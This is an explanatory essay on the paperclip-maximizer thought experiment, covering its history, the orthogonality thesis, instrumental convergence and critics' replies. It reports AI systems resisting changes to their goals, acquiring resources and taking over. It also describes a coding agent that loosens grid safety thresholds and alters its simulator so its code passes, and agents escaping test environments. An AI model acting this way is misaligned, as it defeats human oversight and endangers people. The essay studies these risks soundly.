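# The paperclip scenario: why capable but misaligned AI could cause harm, and how the argument has been received

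## What is the paperclip scenario, and where did it come from?

The paperclip scenario is a thought experiment about a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible and which is capable enough to use the whole planet, including its people, to make them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, used the example in a 2003 academic paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, used it on mailing lists at around the same time, and the two have remained its best-known proponents. Neither predicts an actual glut of paperclips. An older version of the *Paperclip maximizer* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, says the example was chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips are not threatening or emotionally charged, as curing cancer or winning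 a war would be.

### Bostrom's version

The famous paperclip example takes up only two sentences of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a paper of a few pages that Bostrom describes as a cartoonish sketch. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom.

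The first of the two sentences appears in a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One difference is that its motives need not resemble ours. Its highest goal could be to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, but it could equally have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. The second sentence comes near the end, where Bostrom considers how a project might go wrong. The creators might build the machine to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goal system and produce one that converts first the earth and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

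In Bostrom's 2003 paper, nobody tells the machine to make paperclips, although someone does in most retellings. Bostrom doesn't say what the programmers wanted or what their mistake was.

Bostrom gives two reasons why people couldn't just fix the AI. First, a superintelligence would plan better than its opponents and could invent technologies they lack, so it might kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Second, an agent whose top goal is X will not change that goal to Y if it can see that doing so would make X less likely, because X is the only standard it has at that moment for judging the change. Bostrom grants that this may not apply to humans, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal. He restricts the argument to a machine with a definite, explicit goal structure.

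Bostrom's main point was that, by the same reasoning, a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. Since the first top goal may be the last one anybody gets to choose, he called the choice "of the utmost importance" and thought the goal should be philanthropic. He worried less about its exact wording, because people could ask the superintelligence to work out what they would have wanted after long reflection. That helps only if the machine already aims to do what people want, since a paperclip maximizer could work out the same answer without acting on it. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnological weapons.

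Later writers added intermediate steps to the story. In the older LessWrong wiki entry, a machine of roughly human intelligence collects paperclips, earns money to buy them, and perhaps begins to manufacture them. It also improves its own intelligence, because a smarter machine can get more paperclips, and each improvement makes it better at improving itself further. According to the entry, the scenario doesn't require this runaway growth. In a society that had already handed most of its work to machines, an AI of more ordinary ability might take over using some fairly narrow trick.

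### Goals, competence and misalignment

A **final goal** is something an agent values for its own sake, while an **instrumental goal** is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The paperclip maximizer's final goal is to make paperclips. Steel, money and greater intelligence are instrumental goals, and it would stop pursuing any of them that no longer helped it make paperclips.

**Competence**, or capability, is how reliably a system brings about the outcomes it aims at, across many situations, whether or not those outcomes are worth having. The old wiki entry concedes that the machine's conduct may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. It would be stupid for a human, because it would sacrifice life, love and variety, which humans also value, but the machine doesn't value those things.

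A system is **misaligned** if it has goals, or behaves as if it had goals, that its makers or the people it affects do not want. The other failure Bostrom describes, a superintelligence that serves only its creators, would therefore be misaligned for everyone else even though it does what its makers want.

The word "maximizer" has an exact sense too. On the current LessWrong wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* page, which Yudkowsky edited, an expected paperclip maximizer takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips, and it counts them by how long they last. If tᵢ is the number of seconds for which paperclip i exists, the value of a whole history of the universe is

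U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

and the agent picks the action with the highest expected U, that is, the average of U over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Offered a certain thousand paperclips or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million equally durable ones, it gambles, because the gamble is worth ten thousand on average. There is no number at which it has enough. And since human beings appear nowhere in the sum, their survival matters to it only insofar as it changes the count. The agent need not foresee everything: it is sufficient that, of two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one that it expects to bring more paperclips.

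### Mailing lists, Minsky and the 2014 book

The earliest known written use of the paperclip example seems to be Yudkowsky's. On 11 March 2003 he posted to the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, in a thread titled "who cares if humanity is doomed". Without introducing the example, he wrote that the hostile AIs he was talking about would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our full moral architecture.

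Bostrom presented his paper four and a half months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, but he must have written it some time before, so the dates don't settle who had the idea. He cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast that the example was probably his own, according to the transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find a still earlier message that he remembered writing, and apparently nobody has produced it. The LessWrong wiki's revision history shows that it credited first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky alone. The record is consistent with either independent invention or a conversation that neither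 of them wrote down.

In February 2004, Yudkowsky used the example in an argument with Keith Henson on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. Henson doubted that a learning machine would stay fixed on one thing. He suggested that once it thought about what paperclips are for, it might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and finally give up fastening paper in favor of magnetic media. Those changes would make sense for a machine that cared about what paperclips do for people in offices, but Yudkowsky (2004) answered in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* that none of this matters to a mind that only wants paperclips. Such a mind can learn everything relevant to its task while the target stays constant and "only the aim gets updated".

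Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave a similar example. The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports his suggestion that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, Minsky's program would finish its task once it found a proof. Its goal is also one that serious people have had, so the objection that nobody would ask for such a thing doesn't apply.

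Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the paperclip scenario to a wide public. In the book, an AI that manages production in a factory is given the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then ever larger chunks of the observable universe into paperclips. This changed the 2003 version, in which the goal resulted from an unexplained mistake by the programmers. Chen (2014) reports in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom wanted the example to break the habit of picturing a superintelligence as a particularly clever math nerd.

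### Two readings

In what can be called the **instruction reading**, people give the AI a foolish order and it obeys too well. This is still the common way to tell the story. For instance, in his undated essay *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun asks the reader to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible. He suspects that a world committed to that objective would be surprisingly rich, given all the steel and space travel it would need.

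In the **training reading**, nobody mentions paperclips. The developers try to give the AI a sensible goal, but their method doesn't put goals into a machine directly. It adjusts the machine until its behaviour scores well, and the goal that forms inside may be a different one that also happened to score well. From outside, that goal could look random. Yudkowsky explained in 2018 that he had in mind an AI whose goal turns out to be satisfied most efficiently, per gram of material, by tiny molecular structures shaped roughly like paperclips. This is why the entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A note there distinguishes two kinds of failure. Giving the AI the wrong goal is a failure of *outer alignment*. If people supply one goal and the machine's internal processes settle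 on another, that is a failure of *inner alignment*, which Yudkowsky says was the lesson he originally intended.

The early messages don't strongly support Yudkowsky's later claim about what he originally meant. His March 2003 post doesn't explain how the AI came by its goal. In the exchange with Henson, he remarks that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course", which sounds like a warning against building one on purpose. The lost message might support his claim, but for now it rests on his own later word. Bostrom's 2003 version doesn't fit either reading neatly, since nobody in it orders paperclips, yet the fault lies in the design. The strength of the training reading as an argument doesn't depend on this history.

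Which objections apply depends on whether the scenario is read as a problem with the instruction or with the training. The objection that nobody would be silly enough to give that order is fair on the instruction reading, but irrelevant on the training reading, where nobody gives it. Similarly, wording the order better, perhaps by limiting the number of paperclips or forbidding harm to people, is useful if the machine adopts the goal it receives. If training is what goes wrong, the improved wording goes through the same unreliable process as the original.

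Another common reply is that a truly intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant. This works against a story in which the AI misunderstands its instructions, but not against one in which it gets its goal from training, or a careful version in which it gets its goal from instructions, because a machine may understand perfectly what people meant and still act on the goal it has.

The training reading has its own weakness. The instruction reading can simply stipulate the machine's goal, but the training reading depends on the claim that training could plausibly leave a machine with a goal very different from anything its makers rewarded. Anyone who thinks that training tends to produce roughly what it rewards, or that it produces no single overriding goal, can object to that claim, and the objection doesn't apply to the instruction reading.

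### The argument in numbered steps

Stripped of paperclips, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People may build an AI so competent that, if it tried to take control of the resources on which human life depends, they could not stop it.
2. Competence does not fix final goals. An AI of this kind could have more or less any final goal, including one that people find worthless.
3. The final goal it actually has may well be misaligned, because people specified it badly or because training produced something else.
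4. For most final goals, the same few instrumental goals are useful, among them acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping the final goal unchanged.
5. The AI would pursue those instrumental goals far enough to deprive people, permanently, of their lives or of control over their future.
6. So building such an AI, without first solving the problem of its goals, risks a permanent catastrophe, even if nobody involved wishes any harm.

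Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis and premise 4 is instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out both under those names. The two readings differ only in premise 3.

Premise 2 also concerns only what *could* exist, whereas premises 3 and 5 concern what is likely to happen, and one can grant the possibility without granting the likelihood. For example, Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of a list of statements he denied, beginning with orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements under the first heading too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed. A machine that is not automatically nice might still turn out nice through its makers' ordinary efforts, or turn out indifferent to people and do them little damage. The argument needs premises 3 and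 5 to get from Caplan's concession to its conclusion, and the paperclip example assumes both.

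## Can an AI be dangerous because it is competent, without meaning harm?

An AI might hurt people out of malice, because it wants to, or out of incompetence, because it fails at what it is trying to do, like a self-driving car that doesn't recognize a pedestrian. It could also succeed at something people don't want, as the paperclip maximizer does, or do exactly what its user wants when the user means harm. Most films about robots are about malice and most complaints about software are about incompetence, so it is easy to mistake the paperclip scenario for one or the other.

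### Ants, atoms and tumors

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the physicist Stephen Hawking's answers to readers' questions on Reddit. A teacher of AI wrote that the media often presented Hawking's views as a belief in evil AI. The teacher thought the real danger was in edge cases, as with any complex code that people don't fully understand, and that the software was only trying, ruthlessly, to optimize a function people had written. Hawking agreed about the media and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He compared a superintelligent AI to someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill in the way.

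This danger differs from the one the teacher described. Odd behaviour in edge cases is a kind of incompetence, and engineers reduce it by testing and debugging until the program reliably does what its function rewards. If the function is wrong, that testing and debugging makes the program more dangerous.

In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. People are raw material in this example, unlike Hawking's ants, which were only in the way.

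In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that reported Minsky's example, gives an example with a much better goal. People ask a superintelligent AI to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the medical literature, thinks of millions of untested compounds, and gives every living person several kinds of tumor, because testing the compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure. The people who made the request left out things that nobody would need to tell a doctor. A weaker system with the same goal might be very useful, since it could read the literature and suggest compounds but could not give anyone tumors.

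### The same goal at two levels of competence

Suppose people care about two goods, A and B, and they value a situation at A × B, so either good is worthless without the other. Food and drinking water are roughly like this. There are 10 units of resources, and each can provide one unit of A or one of B. At the start, people have 2 units of each good, and 6 units of resources are unused. They then bring in an AI whose score is the amount of A.

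| | A (the AI's score) | B | Unused | Value to people (A × B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Weak optimizer | 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Strong optimizer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weak optimizer can reach only the unused units. It turns them all into A, and people are four times better off. The strong optimizer has the same goal, but it can also reach the resources that provide B. It takes those too, and people are left with nothing of value. Anyone who tested the weak optimizer first would have concluded, correctly for that system, that the score was a good one.

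The decline also wouldn't show up in the score. As the strong optimizer takes B's two units one at a time, the score rises from 8 to 9 to 10 while the value falls from 16 to 9 to 0.

This outcome depends on how the example is set up. If people valued A + B instead, the strong optimizer would do no worse than the weak one, since both would end with a total of 10. If something such as a lock the AI couldn't open protected one unit of B, the strong optimizer would stop at 9 units of A and 1 of B. That result is worth 9, which is worse than the weak optimizer's but better than having no AI. So leaving B out of the score is disastrous only if B matters a great deal and can fall a long way.

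### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved general results of this kind. In their model, a set of attributes describes the world, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. People give a robot a score to increase, which depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot changes the world gradually, and the model assumes that it eventually pushes the score as high as it can go.

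Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute the score includes, and raise its score, so the process wouldn't have settled. This is why B ends at zero in the example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may do no harm, because the lowest level may be tolerable, as with the protected unit of B.

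The second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit, meaning that optimizing an incomplete score will eventually bring people's well-being to or below any given level, however low. This happens whichever attributes the score includes, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the result holds if and only if pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either physically impossible or worse for people than the given level. One sufficient condition, stated loosely, is diminishing returns, where the more there is of an attribute, the less people gain per unit of resources used to increase it.

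Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on the first two, which are easier to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls. In their example, the same happens with any other pair of attributes, so choosing the pair more carefully doesn't solve the problem.

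They also show two ways to avoid this. If the robot leaves the missing attributes as they were, every gain in its score is a real gain. With B held at 2, even the strong optimizer stops at 8 and 2. But it is hard to get a robot to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can keep revising the score. At 8 and 2, another unit of B would add 8 to the value and another unit of A only 2, so people should start rewarding B. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if it doesn't stop them from revising its score. A more competent robot could more easily break both conditions.

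The theorems describe an agent that pursues a fixed score to the very end, but they don't establish whether anyone will build one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also assume a fixed goal, and ask how much information designers would have to put into it to make it safe. They first compare two robots that were given no information about what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network is useless, because it falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images would be catastrophic, because it would do everything in its power to bring about high-scoring scenes, which might look nothing like the world we know.

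Their more realistic case is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. The harm depends on the agent's competence, because an agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted into the codebase.

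Designers could rule out both tricks once they had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The number of bits about people's preferences that the goal must contain is then at least

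(1/a) × [q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

where p is the share of outcomes that are safe, q is how often the agent must end up with a safe one, and a is the chance that any given outcome is attainable. The factor 1/a is there because the designers need a long list of fallbacks in case their first choices turn out to be impossible.

Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the agent has to end safely half the time. The formula then gives about nine billion bits. That is far too many for human raters to supply one yes-or-no judgement at a time, but it is only about a gigabyte, and people have written far more than that about what they want. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that designers would need to specify perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

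The model also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences aren't like that, since anyone who knows that flooding one town is bad can infer that flooding the next would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes wouldn't help much, but only for a special case in which all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. They also note that many AI systems stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly optimize a fixed goal in use. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

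They also have the more hopeful result that, under mild conditions, some goal makes a suitably limited agent better than no agent, however little the designers can convey about people's preferences. This matches the weak optimizer in the table, which was helpful even with the wrong score because it couldn't do very much.

### Aligned systems and dangerous knowledge

In all these cases the machine itself has the wrong goal. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be dangerous even if each system did what its makers wanted, because the basic problem is the power it confers. A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern materials and semiconductors, but also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen suggests there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make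 and could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one so far, but a superintelligence that sped up science could find one much sooner and would let people with little expertise use it.

Nielsen's example of such people is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse and had chemical and biological weapons programs. They killed dozens of people, far fewer than they hoped, and might have killed more with a more competent assistant. An aligned AI would presumably refuse to help, but Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents by retraining it for a few hundred dollars. Armies and others would also build systems with fewer restrictions.

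A system that helps a cult is aligned with its user but not with everyone else. Nielsen's argument therefore still involves a harmful goal, but the goal comes from a person who uses the machine's competence to pursue it. Some of his cases involve no harmful goal at all. Scientists were working out of curiosity on elements of mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize, until many of them publicly gave up the work as too dangerous. If they had continued and a microbe had escaped, the harm would have come from skilled work combined with a mistake about its consequences.

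Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will cope. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and AI can help with both. Countries dealt with the ozone hole in a similar way, through the Montreal Protocol. He answers that this works only if dangerous capabilities arrive slowly enough, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that experts can miss a sudden change, but not that institutions fail afterwards, and sceptics can point out that there are still fewer than ten nuclear powers.

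In another reply, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that if one superintelligence ends up dominating all the others, its goals will determine what happens, so aligning it is what matters. Nielsen responds that alignment is necessary, but that companies already pay for plenty of it because well-behaved systems sell better, and that this work brings superintelligence closer. This bears on where the next researcher should work, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's point about a dominant system, since one with good goals could also keep people from getting recipes for ruin. If there are several rival systems instead, those that refuse to help with such recipes would have to stay ahead of those that agree, and Nielsen is right that nothing guarantees this.

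### Does the machine intend to kill?

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. The categories are, in order, unintentional deaths and deaths intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first of them.

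Misaligned AI can cause harm with or without intending to. In the unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights, take over most work and become the main consumers. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and most people who are still alive starve. In the intentional scenario, two AI systems take control after a war, build an economy that doesn't need people, and then harvest living things, including humans, for building materials and fuel.

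The second ending closely resembles Yudkowsky's remark about atoms. Critch and Tsimerman class it as intentional, which seems right, because a paperclip maximizer that took people apart for their atoms would be killing them on purpose to make more paperclips. If it only used up the farmland, their deaths would be a side effect, like those of Hawking's ants. So saying that the machine "doesn't mean harm" can only mean that it doesn't value harm for its own sake, though it might still plan a great deal of harm. The boundary between intentional and unintentional harm is blurry even in Critch and Tsimerman's own stories, since machines in the unintentional one kill violent protesters "as pests".

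The taxonomy doesn't separate competence from incompetence. The harm in the scenario about states has as much to do with bad engineering as with anyone's wish to kill. Leaders program fleets of drones to strike back whenever an enemy crosses certain lines, but the counterattacks are excessive, and each one sets off the next.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who worry about superintelligence treat intelligence as a potion that can grant any wish. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science excerpt from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, one domain at a time, and that faster computing can't replace this testing. Without human cooperation, a machine seeking power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who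 argues that an AI that had designed a better chip to run on would still need a factory, a lot of energy and materials from all over the world to make it.

Pinker also argues that being smart doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone. That answers the fear of malice well, but Hawking and Yudkowsky weren't relying on malice. His point about power is more relevant. A brain in a vat, however clever, has hardly any competence because it can't bring much about. Pinker is in effect denying the argument's first premise, that people may build an AI they couldn't stop. If he is right, the table and the theorems are still correct, but no machine will ever be the strong optimizer.

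The usual reply is that people are already cooperating. AI agents now write and run software, spend money and send people instructions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments in 2026 and hacked other systems. Nielsen gives older examples of people handing control to machines. Trading algorithms contributed to the flash crash of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and the Soviet Union designed a system to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were dead. Pinker recalls that in the film *2001* an astronaut disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. Nielsen doubts that a system many people depend on would be so easy to disable, and asks whether anyone could turn off Facebook.

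Critch and Tsimerman describe how an AI might act in the physical world without a body of its own. In their story, a strong taboo keeps general AI systems from acting on people without consent, so companies run by AI hire people to carry out its instructions. A narrower AI that produces social media content asks a robotics company for robots to entertain its viewers, and the company supplies them at a discount as a publicity stunt. Later the AI sends one of the robots with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who copies the code of a general system for it. The story is fiction, and its plot depends on a sizeable minority of humanity siding with the machines in a war. But the AI gets the robots and the code by ordinary means, and the people who help it don't have to know what they are helping with.

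Some of Pinker's evidence is also out of date. In 2018 he could describe every AI system as an idiot savant, hardly able to take on problems it hadn't been set up for, but this is no longer true of general-purpose models. Naam's argument about factories is stronger. It suggests that an AI would gain physical power over months or years, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that kind of delay would give people time to revise a bad score. But people would have to notice that something was wrong, and in the example with A and B the score kept improving to the end.

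If the AI in that example had been scored on A × B, both the weak and the strong optimizer would have stopped at 5 of each, for a value of 25, and the extra competence would have done no damage. Competence by itself explains only how much a system could change and how hard it would be to stop. To explain why the change would be for the worse, the argument also needs a wrong goal, in the machine or in the person using it, or a serious mistake about the consequences. In the paperclip scenario the machine has the wrong goal, and many people doubt that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could have such a stupid goal.

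## Could a highly intelligent system have a goal as pointless as making paperclips?

Bostrom's answer is yes. His orthogonality thesis, premise 2 of the argument, holds that in principle an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. In 2012 he described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the decimal places of pi forever.

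### What the thesis does and doesn't claim

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting his pains moved to Tuesdays. Bostrom's "intelligence" covers only this kind of skill, which is also what matters to anyone who gets in the way.

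The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but says it is false if taken literally. He sets aside two kinds of goal, neither of which includes making paperclips: goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material.

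A more important limit is that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

People often treat the thesis as a forecast anyway. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people move from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "there is a substantial chance of one" and then to "intelligence and goals are unrelated, so a friendly one is extremely unlikely". It also reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility, so the wording of the first poll may have caused some of the confusion.

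The same post gives several reasons why intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with. Copying human brains, motives included, might be the easiest way to build a very capable AI. And it might be very hard to predict social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom goes beyond that thesis when he claims that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human values. This further claim is about likelihood and needs its own evidence.

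### Reason, desire and swapping the target

One argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs move people to act only in combination with a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn everything about human suffering without gaining any wish to prevent it. The knowledge would only affect how the machine went about making paperclips.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the thesis can survive without it. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. A 2014 commentary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, points out that his defence relies on the possibility of final goals that are overwhelming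 and stable. An example that assumes such a goal won't persuade anyone who doubts that a mind can have one.

 Armstrong's main argument is more practical, and readers who reject Hume's view may find it stronger. It starts from a textbook planner, which chooses in the same way as the paperclip maximizer. It gives each available action a score,

score(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

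and takes the action with the highest score. P holds everything the planner knows about what its actions would lead to, and U is the value it puts on each outcome. Replacing U with a different function changes what the planner tries to bring about but leaves its knowledge and its method of search as they were. If a programmer flips the sign of a chess program's evaluation, the same search starts looking for ways to lose.

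Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for machines built like this. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that does about as well as any agent could at collecting whatever reward it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment in which an agent with such unlimited abilities tries to design an intelligent machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who thinks no intelligent machine could have goal G must think that even this designer would fail. They must also think that a human society would fail, even if it had a million years to work on the problem and faced a credible threat of destruction if it didn't succeed.

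Many systems, including neural networks, have no separate U to replace. Armstrong accepts this and suggests other constructions. One uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. A human-level AI that wants paperclips could ask the oracle which of its options would produce the most, then choose that one. Together they would make a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks this is impossible would have to explain why a machine that can predict the consequences of actions could not do so when its predictions are used for a pointless goal.

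Armstrong also points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard and cleverly at almost anything the gunman wants, however pointless, and that employees do much the same for a salary. He proposes combining the threat and the worker into one program, so that the task, which is only a means for the worker, becomes the goal of the whole program. He thinks these arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of machines that people could actually build, but he doesn't consider them proof.

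### Would a general intelligence reconsider its goals?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for one kind of intelligence but think the larger argument then fails. They reduce that argument to two premises: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

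Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. They say an AI would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater, to escape human control. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid, so they try using the same meaning throughout.

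They think orthogonality loses its support if both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, often for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of such reflection.

If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon can't see how the AI would become dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than people without threatening anyone, because they process nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, a game-playing AI would have to consider things outside the game and recognize, for example, that more computing power would improve its play. But they think general intelligence consists of taking this kind of wider view. An adult playing a small child can do this, see that winning isn't the point, and let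 the child win.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary super-Go program. Believers in the risk expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and perhaps to consider killing everyone who might interfere. Yet they assume it would never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second. They still think a powerful instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

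The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the original argument. In their paper, Müller and Cannon list four ways an intelligent agent might keep a bad goal, and Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through them:

- The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can.
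- It might be able to reflect but not bother. He expects it to think about its instrumental goals all the time, but says nobody knows how often it would question its final goal. That may depend on its design.
- It might reflect but never revise its final goal. He thinks this is what would usually happen.
- It might revise its goal and then not act on the new one. He rejects this too, because in AI research a system's goal simply is what it acts to achieve.

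He supports the third possibility with the argument Bostrom made in 2003. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so in most situations it would keep the goal it has.

Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will maintain a heap as large as Kebnekaise, a mountain in Sweden, containing 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer rewrites its own final goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

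Häggström agrees that the super-Go program could consider every thought on the list, but it would not necessarily accept them. If utility means games won, "Killing all humans has negative utility" is false, and a more intelligent system should be less likely to believe something false. If the sentence instead means that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the program could agree and carry on, because its only goal is to win at Go.

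Häggström's argument about validity is stronger. Instrumental intelligence need not be narrow. AIXI, in theory, plans across every environment a computer could simulate, and its reward function never changes. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine would stop short of questioning its goal. It could question the goal and still keep it, because considering another goal is different from adopting it. The adult who lets a child win a game does so because they already care about the child's enjoyment. The orthogonality thesis also requires only that some highly intelligent agent could keep a pointless goal, so examples of people who revised their goals don't refute it.

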